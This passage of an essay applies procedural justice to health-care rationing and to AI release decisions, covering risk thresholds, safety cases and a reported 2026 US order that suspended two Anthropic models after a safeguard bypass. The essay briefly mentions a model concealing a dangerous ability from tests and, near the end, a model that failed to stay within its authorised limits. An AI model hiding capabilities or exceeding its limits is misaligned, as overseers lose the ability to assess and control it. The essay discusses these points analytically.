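- Appeals and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
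- Enforcement: the body itself or a public regulator makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Suppose a regional health fund has £4 million left. It could buy a cancer drug for 40 dying patients at £100,000 each, which would extend their lives by an average of six months, or it could pay for 400 hip replacements at £10,000 each. Some board members prefer the hip replacements because they would do more good. Others prefer the drug because the cancer patients are much worse off. Both reasons meet the relevance condition, but the fact that the chairman's brother works for the drug company would not.

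The board chooses the hip replacements and publishes its reasons. A cancer patient appeals, citing a new trial showing that a blood test can pick out the quarter of patients who gain 1.7 years each. The others gain only about 0.1 years (¼ × 1.7 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.5). By treating only the ten patients who gain most, the fund can provide 17 of the drug's 20 extra years of life for £1 million and still pay for 300 hip replacements. The patient could make this appeal because the board's published reasons showed that it had relied on an average.

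The next time a drug helps some patients much more than others, the board should follow the same reasoning or explain why the case is different. Daniels and Sabin expect these decisions to build up into something like case law. Hampshire hopes for something similar in disarmament talks, where he thinks a rough sense of fairness could grow step by step.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. It publishes its reasoning, consults on drafts and hears appeals. NICE let the drug company Eisai see the economic model behind its advice on an Alzheimer's drug, but refused to supply a version that the company could run with different figures. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair, without deciding whether the advice was right. Eisai's complaint was that it couldn't properly test NICE's reasons,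 which would have been a good complaint even if NICE had made no mistake in its advice.

### Whether relevant reasons bring substance back in

Critics object that the relevance condition is not really procedural. Suppose a member of the fund's board wants to give priority to hip patients under 60, because they have more years to benefit. Some people think age is relevant, and others think considering it is discrimination. The board can't decide whether to consider age without taking a view about fairness. Asking fair-minded people doesn't avoid this, because the board would first have to decide who is fair-minded. If it excludes anyone who wants to consider age, the people it asks will only repeat its own opinion.

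Daniels and Sabin can reply that they only ever meant the process to choose within a range of reasonable decisions, which makes health-care rationing a case of quasi-pure procedural justice. The relevance condition rules out favours for the chairman's brother but leaves open the choice between the drug and the hip replacements. People can also agree that a reason is relevant without agreeing how much it should count.

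This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it limits what the four conditions can justify. A 61-year-old who is denied an operation can admit that the board published its reasons and considered his appeal, and still say that it should have ignored his age. If he is right, the decision falls outside the range, and the board's openness does not change that. The board, like Hart's scorer, can be mistaken even if its ruling is final.

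The original conditions also include little about who sits on the board or whom it must hear before it decides. In 2005, Jennifer Gibson and colleagues proposed a fifth condition, that the board should reduce differences in power among the people taking part. *Open and Inclusive*, a 2023 World Bank report, goes further. It bases fair decisions about health spending on equality, impartiality and consistency over time, and its practical criteria include public participation, reason-giving, revision and accurate information. The requirement for accurate information would be hard to justify if the results didn't matter.

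Evidence about how well the approach works is limited. Researchers tried it with health managers in the Mbarali district of Tanzania, and Maluka and colleagues reported in 2011 that it helped make priority-setting more open. But the managers had little money and had to follow national guidelines, so they could decide only a few things. The study is stronger evidence that officials can use the four conditions than that patients get fairer decisions. To show that the decisions are fairer, researchers would need some way to judge them, and people turned to a fair process partly because they disagree about how to judge them.

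### Experiments on feeling fairly treated

Psychologists can more easily measure whether people think a procedure was fair. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want to present their own case because it gives them some control over the result. In 1990 Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value a voice for other reasons too. They gave students a task and a target for how much of it to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to make any difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest. But those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, so influence can't be the only reason people value a voice.

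Van den Bos and colleagues (1997) asked when a fair procedure makes people happier with what they get. In one experiment, participants received lottery tickets for their work, and some had a say in how the experimenter would share out the tickets. Some learned how many tickets another participant had received. Participants who didn't know this judged their own share largely by whether they had had a say, which mattered much less to those who did know. In a 1998 follow-up, the researchers found that participants also relied more on the procedure when they didn't know whether the person in charge was trustworthy.

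Both results suggest that people use the procedure as a substitute for information they lack. The procedure may also matter less to people who are already sure which outcome is right. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) studied Americans' views about Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whose mother drowned while bringing him to Florida. His relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, and his father wanted him back in Cuba. In April 2000 federal agents took the boy from the relatives' house by force, and he later went home with his father. In surveys before and after these events, people's strong moral convictions about where he belonged predicted whether they thought the outcome was fair, but their earlier views of the procedure's fairness did not.

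Hampshire says that people can respect a process and still feel "detestation of the outcome", particularly in democracies. The González case suggests that this is harder than he implies when people think a grave wrong is at stake. But Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined the evidence in 2008 and argued that procedures still mattered to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen denied this.

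None of these experiments shows that the participants were treated fairly. The students who gave their opinion too late felt better about a target they could no longer affect. An employer could exploit this by deciding whom to dismiss and then holding a sympathetic consultation. Solum quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Alice Kaswan that officials might claim to have solved the problem of unfair treatment merely because every group took part.

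The experiment with lottery tickets is even more worrying, because people rely most on the procedure when they can't see what others got, which is also when they are least able to notice an unfair share. A company that listens politely to its staff but keeps salaries secret may seem fairer than one that publishes salaries.

Still, the students' feeling may have been partly right. If Ceva is right, listening to people is one way of respecting them, and can be worth doing even after the decision has been made. For example, a judge may let a victim speak after passing a sentence that the law requires. But the judge must be honest about what the statement can change, and the employer who holds a consultation on Tuesday is not being honest about what the consultation can change.

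### A checklist

The features can conflict, and sometimes people have good reason to do without one. An ambulance crew can't hold a hearing before deciding whom to treat first, and a court may have to keep some of its reasons secret to protect a child. A missing feature therefore calls for an explanation, but the procedure isn't necessarily unfair.

- Is the person deciding free of any personal stake in the result?
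- Can those with most to lose put their case, and answer the case against them, while it can still make a difference?
- Did someone fix the rules before knowing whom they would favour?
- Do similar cases get similar treatment, and does someone explain any differences?
- Are the real reasons public, with enough of the evidence for an outsider to test them?
- Can people challenge the decision before someone who did not make it, and can new evidence change it?
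- Does anyone have the power to enforce these requirements?

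## Which parts of an AI release decision have an independent standard

A company deciding whether to release an AI model has to settle several questions. Some, like whether Peter broke into the house, have a correct answer however they are decided. Others are more like the choice between a cancer drug and hip replacements, where no independent standard determines the answer. There, the justification for the decision depends much more on the procedure being fair, so it helps to separate the questions before judging how the company decides.

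Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at planning laboratory experiments. Scientists could use it to develop vaccines, but someone might also use it to make a biological weapon. The company must decide whether to make the model available, restrict it or withhold it.

### From tests to a decision

The company first maps the steps that could lead to harm. For a biological attack, a group must think of the attack, obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it. Evaluators then test how much the model could help at each step, for instance by comparing how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model. These tests and the analysis around them make up the risk evaluation.

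Next, the company compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated level of estimated harm, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an extra attack that kills 1,000 people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The amount of computing used in training is even easier to measure, but they would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

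Some invented figures show how a company could derive one threshold from the other. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that some group is ready to attempt an attack and lacks only the know-how. To stay within a risk threshold of 1 in 100,000, the model may raise that group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point (1/500 × 0.005 = 1/100,000). If safeguards would stop nine in ten such groups from getting the model's help, the model may raise the chance of success by up to 5 percentage points for a group that does get help. The company could then set its limit for release at half a point without safeguards and 5 points with them.

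If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards and tests again. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or improve security so that nobody can steal a copy.

The company may then set out its reasons in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case has four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The arguments give reasons to believe the model meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and how. As well as showing that it followed its own policy, the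 company must explain why a model that stays below its capability thresholds is safe enough.

The developer writes the safety case, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. Reviewers treat the model as unsafe unless the argument convinces them, which is the reverse of presuming a defendant innocent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that the company's executives usually make the final decision.

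### Three questions in one decision

Whoever signs off is answering three questions, even if the paperwork mentions only the first.

| Question | Is there an independent standard? | What could reveal a mistake? | Kind of procedural justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm would release cause? | Yes, what would in fact happen | An attack that investigators trace to the model, or a better test | Imperfect |
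| How much risk is acceptable? | People dispute the standard, and it may leave a range | A convincing argument that the company gave a harm or benefit the wrong weight | Imperfect if one answer is correct, quasi-pure if there is a range |
| Who bears the risk, and who gets the benefit? | Partly, since some divisions are plainly unfair | Finding people who bear the risk and gain nothing | At most quasi-pure, and only under fair background conditions |

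### What harm would release cause?

If the company releases the model, someone either will or won't use it in an attack that would otherwise have failed. The answer doesn't depend on the company's opinion, and evaluators who follow every rule can still get it wrong. They can also misjudge how likely their evidence makes an attack.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why such mistakes are likely. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and researchers don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. The tests may also miss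 a dangerous ability if the model conceals it.

Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as getting the idea for an attack, acquiring the pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the overall risk. This makes it harder to aim for a low total, but small errors in the same direction multiply. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate will be 1/32 of the true value.

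A harmless release does little to show that an estimate of the risk was right. A release with a 1 per cent chance of disaster will be harmless 99 times in 100. The probability of 100 harmless releases in a row is about 0.90 if the risk each time is 0.1 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 0.37 if it is 1 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), so even that record is only about two and a half times as likely under the lower risk.

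Withholding a model leaves even less to check. Suppose a company considers 20 models, releases 15 and withholds 5, and someone uses one of the 15 in an attack. People can see, at least in hindsight, that releasing that model was a mistake, but they can't see how many of the five withheld models would have done no harm. A company that withheld every model would never have a visible failure, however many vaccines its models might have helped to develop. Courts also find it hard to discover their mistakes, but a lawyer can re-examine the evidence from a burglary years later, whereas nobody can investigate the effects of a release that never happened.

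As partial substitutes, the company can keep testing the model, let a small group of scientists use it, or watch what happens when a rival releases something similar. But the scientists may include nobody with bad intentions, and the rival's model may have different safeguards. Withholding a model from the public still leaves some risk, because someone may steal it.

The people who decide whether to release a model face opposing pressures. Critics can blame them for a harmful release but can rarely prove that they withheld a harmless model, which encourages caution. Withholding a model also loses them income, which encourages release. There is no reason to expect these two pressures to balance.

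### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose release brings a benefit *B* if nothing goes wrong and a harm *H* if something does, and the harm has probability *q*. If withholding the model counts as zero, release has an expected gain of (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*. This is positive when

*q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

The same reasoning gives a jury its threshold of proof. If the harm is ten times as great as the benefit, the limit on *q* is 1/11 (about 9 per cent). If it is 1,000 times as great, the limit is 1/1,001 (about 0.1 per cent). So if a risk evaluation puts *q* at 1 per cent, the rule favours release when *H*/*B* is 10 and forbids it when *H*/*B* is 1,000. The answer changes at a ratio of 99. If people would enjoy the benefit even when the harm occurs, the limit becomes *B*/*H*, which makes little difference: it is 10 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

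The ratio also affects how much to restrict the model. Suppose safeguards would cut *q* from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but would also block some legitimate requests, reducing the benefit by a fifth. The table gives the expected gain from each option, with the full benefit counted as 1.

| Option | *H*/*B* = 10 | *H*/*B* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 |
| Release it without safeguards | 0.89 | −9.01 |
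| Release it with safeguards | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Someone who accepts a ratio of 10 should release the model without safeguards, and someone who accepts 1,000 should require them. More testing could change *q*, but it couldn't determine which column they should use.

Regulators of other dangerous activities have had to choose risk limits. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, while some looked at risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year. Britain accepts the first figure for transporting dangerous substances, which is 1,000 times the level that Switzerland treats as unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations.

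A correct limit could exist despite these differences, since the activities differ in their benefits and in how much it costs to make them safer, and some of the regulators may be wrong. But it is hard to believe that a limit of 1 in a million could be right and 1 in 1.1 million wrong. The standard probably rules out the extremes and allows a range of limits between them.

Many regulators set two risk thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one needs no further attention. Between the two, companies must reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth, so they can't simply choose any level of risk in that range. For example, if a cheap filter would halve the risk, the company has to install it.

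### The value judgement inside the tests

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gives a reason to doubt that evaluators can report the facts and leave all the value judgements to whoever signs off. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a medicine contains no poison than that its label is the right colour.

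Suppose evaluators give a laboratory task to 80 novices, half of whom can use the model. Ten of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with six of the 40 without it. This difference is not significant by the usual statistical convention, so the evaluators might report that they found no evidence of a dangerous effect. But the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point fall in the success rate to a 27-point rise. The convention limits how often researchers announce an effect that isn't there. When the danger is missing a real effect, evaluators may have good reason to require less evidence before warning of one.

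One reply is that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because the evaluators could report the range from −7 to 27 and let the company decide what to do about it. This is good advice, and it moves one value judgement to where other people can see it, but the evaluators still make others when they decide how many novices to recruit, which kinds of attack to study and when to stop looking for ways around the safeguards. These decisions all depend partly on how bad it would be to miss something. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, likewise says that many risk assessments contain moral values, which people need to identify and state openly.

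The harm a model would enable a terrorist to do is still a matter of fact, even though value judgements can affect what evaluators report about the model. The procedure remains imperfect, although the people carrying it out need to answer part of the second question before they can finish answering the first.

### How developers define tolerable risk

Several large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13.

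The companies did better at describing the outcomes they want to prevent. Meta scored 75 per cent on this part because it names a catastrophic outcome for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI mentions more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

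The companies have said something about *H* but have not stated the highest acceptable *q*. Two companies could both call thousands of deaths severe, while one would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing them and the other would refuse at 1 in a million. Many capability thresholds are similarly incomplete, using terms such as "meaningful uplift" with no definition of how much help to an attacker is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within its stated tolerance, and that none documented how it set that tolerance. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public views on it.

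These scores measure what companies have published, so a careful company that writes little may score lower than a careless one with a good document. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that other people might score some passages differently. Scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, replaced its policy in February 2026.

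If a company publishes the level of risk it will tolerate, other people can object to the figure, compare it with particular decisions, and notice if the company later raises it. Without a published figure, the company can decide after seeing the test results that whatever risk it found is tolerable, like the council that adds points for illness after reading the applications. A precise figure can still be unacceptable, as a 5 per cent chance of mass death would be.

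### Comparing risk with what rivals already pose

Some companies assess a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it would add to that from models rivals have already released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks allowed for this, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company might, for example, relax its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

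If anyone planning an attack can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on a second model may inconvenience scientists without making anybody safer. Estimating the harm a release would cause therefore means estimating what difference it would make. Koessler and colleagues generally favour marginal risk where AI adds to an existing danger, but they would state it in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

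Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company may overestimate what a rival's model can do, or overlook safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Even if it gets both right, weaker safeguards on a second model can still increase the risk. Bad medical advice, for example, does more harm as more people receive it, and someone might combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

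Even if every comparison were accurate, small increases in risk could still add up. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and 20 companies each release a model that adds 0.05 percentage points. Each company can say that it adds half the limit, but together they add one percentage point, ten times the limit. Williams and colleagues warn that small increases could accumulate unnoticed in this way, or that one company's lower standards could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

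Marginal risk therefore helps answer the question about harm, because a company needs it to predict what its release would change, but it can't show that the resulting danger is acceptable. If a company and its rivals all follow the rule "no worse than our rivals", each company's standard depends on what the others decide, and nothing outside their decisions limits the total danger. The rule is then not an independent standard, even though anyone can state it without describing how the company made its decision.

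### Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

The release formula compares total harm with total benefit, so it can't distinguish between ways of sharing them. Suppose a release affects a million people. In one version, everyone gains a benefit worth 10 and bears an expected harm of 4, for an expected net gain of 6 each. In the other, half of them gain 20 each and bear no risk, while the other half gain nothing and bear an expected harm of 8 each. The totals are identical, but in the second version half a million people are made worse off so that the others can gain.

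This resembles a problem of fair division, except that Ann and Ben had agreed to share a cake and could each judge the pieces. A woman who has never used the company's model has not agreed to run the risk of an engineered epidemic. She may not know that the model exists, and she can't decline her share of the risk or swap it for someone else's. In principle, those who gain could compensate those at risk. If each paid 10 to a person at risk, those who gain would be ahead by 10 and those at risk by 2. But it would be hard to identify everyone at risk, and the payment would be of little use to anyone who died.

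If the company needed everyone's consent to a release, any one person could block it, even if it would help everybody else. The same rule would prevent people from driving, since cars endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. If the company needed consent only from its users, it would leave out the people with the best reason to object, who could be harmed by the release without ever using the product.

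The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a position between the two. In his view, everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but other considerations can override it. Exposing someone to a risk can be fair if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits that person. For example, pedestrians bear some risk from other people's cars, but in return they can take taxis, receive deliveries and call ambulances, which makes the exchange fair even without a formal agreement.

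In the first version of the release, everyone gains overall, so it seems to meet Hansson's condition. The second version fails if we consider it alone, but the half a million people who lose from it might gain from other technologies that put the first group at risk. Whether a release passes therefore depends heavily on how much we include in the system. Almost any release will pass if the system includes all of modern technology, because most people are better off with modern technology than without it, but hardly any will pass if the system is a single release, because somebody will bear a little risk without benefiting. A reasonable middle course might be to consider the company's models together over several years, but that boundary doesn't follow from Hansson's principle alone.

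Whether a particular group gains overall is partly a factual question. A company may claim that its model will benefit everyone by speeding up medical research. That could be true, but it needs evidence as much as the claim that the model is safe does, and the company has a reason to be optimistic about both.

Some regulators limit how risks may fall on particular people. According to Koessler and colleagues, many have one threshold for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill a group, and American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Such rules exclude some unfair divisions of risk but don't select a single fair one. They also apply to a known area around a site, whereas a cyberattack or an epidemic could reach people anywhere.

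### Whether one standard could settle everything

A supporter of cost-benefit analysis will object that the second and third questions do have right answers, because the acceptable risk is whatever produces the greatest expected surplus of benefit over harm. People may not know the true values of *B* and *H*, but a right answer can exist even if nobody can find it, as it did for Ruth and Daniel with the ring. The whole release decision would then be a case of imperfect procedural justice.

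This holds even if the calculation is difficult. Maritime regulators have attempted a similar one. They estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues note that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect gains such as scientific advances. A better measure might solve that problem, but no measure of benefit will settle how to compare deaths now with deaths in fifty years, or how cautious to be when nobody trusts the estimates.

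People also dispute whether to add things up this way at all. One technical sense of risk listed in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) is the statistical expectation of unwanted events. By that measure, a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is the same as 10 certain deaths. Many people would consider the two quite different, because a single disaster can destroy a whole town or because, in the second case, we know that somebody will die.

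Others think that rights settle the matter. If the woman who never used the model has a right not to be put in danger for other people's profit, then large benefits to them don't justify the risk to her. This explains what is wrong with the second way of sharing the million people's risks and benefits, while simple cost-benefit analysis can't. But an absolute right against risk would forbid driving, so people who defend the right need to say how small a risk must be to not violate it, or what can outweigh the right, which is much the same choice of limits that everyone else faces.

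Both standards are better at excluding decisions than at selecting one. Both rule out a release that has a 10 per cent chance of killing thousands of people and makes a product only slightly more convenient. Neither clearly settles whether the limit should be 1 in a million or 1 in 2 million unless people first agree on weights that they can reasonably dispute. There may be a correct set of weights that nobody can prove correct, in which case a company could choose the wrong limit and no outsider could prove the mistake. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the choice "pure", and not to expect better tests or a better formula to end the argument.

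### Using pure procedural justice to settle the conflict

A different approach is to let a fair procedure settle conflicts that standards can't. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (De Fine Licht, 2025) proposes this for public bodies that use AI. As well as disagreement, he cites incommensurable values, which he argues can leave a choice where, roughly, neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. If that is true of a choice, no evidence or argument will reveal a best option, because there isn't one.

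Before turning to a procedure, however, he would eliminate the options he can rule out by reasoning. He would drop an option if another is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others, or if it is worse than another on every reasonable interpretation of a vague standard such as "fair" or "transparent".

The same idea applies to the laboratory model. Suppose reasonable people put *H*/*B* anywhere between 50 and 500. At 50, releasing the model with safeguards has an expected gain of 0.77, compared with 0.49 without them. At 500, the figures are 0.55 and −4.01. Throughout this range, releasing the model with safeguards is better than releasing it without them or withholding it, so people whose ratios differ by a factor of ten can still agree on what to do. If reasonable ratios ran from 10 to 1,000 instead, withholding the model would never be best, but people could still disagree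 about whether to release it with or without safeguards. A company can therefore sometimes avoid a dispute about values by finding a better safeguard.

For the conflicts that remain, de Fine Licht relies on deliberation followed by a method such as voting. His procedure must satisfy six conditions: publicity, relevant reasons, inclusion of everyone affected, fair terms of cooperation, a chance to appeal and revise, and enforcement. Four of these closely resemble the conditions Daniels and Sabin set for health-care rationing. He rejects a random choice among the remaining options because people affected by an important decision are owed reasons. This objection holds for model releases. If a company tossed a coin between two sets of safeguards, it would treat both proposals equally but give the people at risk no reason why they had to bear that risk.

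He tests his framework on a system that the Swedish Public Employment Service used to decide what support jobseekers should get. A neural network, whose reasoning is hard to follow, predicted the results correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a simpler model that was easier to understand. This small gain could matter to many people, since the agency makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. But jobseekers also have an interest in understanding why the agency turned them down, and the law requires it to justify its decisions.

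De Fine Licht's solution is better described as quasi-pure procedural justice than as pure procedural justice, the term he uses. The agency must first respect the law and basic democratic values and eliminate the inferior options, so a vote can't make just any outcome acceptable. He also thinks a just procedure will probably produce trustworthy AI systems, which suggests that people can judge a system's trustworthiness without knowing how the agency chose it.

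His proposal is also harder to apply to a company that releases a model. The Swedish agency acts on behalf of citizens, who can vote for a different government, and it can at least identify the jobseekers its system affects. The company would have to include people in countries where it has no office, explain a risk it can barely estimate, and accept that they might refuse. If it consulted only its customers and employees, it would be asking the people who gain most from the release how much risk everyone else should accept.

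## How fair present procedures for releasing AI models are

AI companies in the United States have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce issued a directive that led Anthropic to disable its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. According to Stan (2026) in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline. In *AISN #75*, the Center for AI Safety expects such interventions to become more frequent as models become more powerful.

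A procedure for deciding whether to release a model can be fair to the developer but unfair to people the model might harm, or the reverse. The developer needs to know what rules apply, what it has supposedly done wrong and how to appeal. People the model might harm need somebody to hear them or speak for them before the decision.

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials about a way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

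The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

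Journalists who saw the letter disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters' report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), says he noted a risk of military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia using the models. Bloomberg's report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (also in The Straits Times), says he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws about civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both could be right if Lutnick named the danger that the law covers without explaining why these models posed it. That would also fit Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, which complains that the company received no specific details.

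Anthropic and government officials also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) say that the company failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and released the model knowing that someone might get past its safeguards. Anthropic replies that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that other public models could already do what the company had been shown. It says that almost no new model could be released if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

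Part of this dispute has an independent standard, because people can test whether other models gave an attacker the same help. Anthropic later reported such tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the results supported its claim. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting its position. Testing alone can't determine whether a small weakness justifies withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

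### No agreed test

In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the AI newsletter Transformer accepts that governments probably need to oversee truly dangerous models, but calls the directive arbitrary. The government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous, and it acted after customers had begun to rely on the model. Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

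Officials had a rough threshold in mind. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they didn't surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. But a developer couldn't have used this threshold to plan a release, because nobody had published a way to measure it. Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a weakness in a model's safeguards.

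A government facing a new danger may have to act without a rule, so the missing threshold doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The government would have a better excuse if the question had taken officials by surprise, but they were already discussing a formal review of new models in May. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. On 2 June the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. Ten days later, Anthropic learned that the government would also use compulsion.

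The legal basis was uncertain too. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on exports of new technologies, using a power that one expert said the department had never used before. Other experts told Reuters that companies generally don't export AI models but let people use them remotely, which the export regulations don't control. If these experts are right, Anthropic could hardly have foreseen that the law applied.

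The officials' impartiality is also in doubt. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A week after the directive, Axios (2026) asked President Trump whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a threat to national security. He answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," and said a summit had left him with the impression that Amodei was "nice" and "smart".

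None of this proves that officials acted out of dislike. A developer's attitude can be relevant, since a company that dismisses warnings is more dangerous than one that acts on them. Whether the president likes the company's chief executive doesn't show what its model can do, but officials can judge the company's attitude by how quickly it investigates reports and fixes faults.

Equal treatment is harder to assess. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal and civil penalties. Officials could defend the difference by saying that Anthropic's model was already public and that the company had refused to withdraw it. Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix the problem.

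### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes to the safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told the company its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made more changes. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

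Anthropic had added an automated filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company also agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promises the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and substantial computing power for government testing and research.

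The testing was the fairest part of the episode. Technical staff on both sides examined the same problem, the government rejected a repair it thought inadequate, and the decision changed in response to better evidence. The promise of computing power was less clearly fair. It may help the government test models, but a company that can't sell its main product is in a poor position to refuse. If officials can ask for resources while they are deciding whether to lift a ban, observers can't easily tell a safety measure from a concession made to get the ban lifted.

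No independent body heard an appeal. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the application would have gone to the department that had imposed the ban. The agreement also left other companies without a procedure. OpenAI couldn't see what Anthropic and the government were discussing, even though its own release was on hold. People involved told Axios that much work remained on a framework with clear timelines and transparency standards.

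### Developers judging their own models

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up income from a new product, so a developer can sometimes decide against its own commercial interest.

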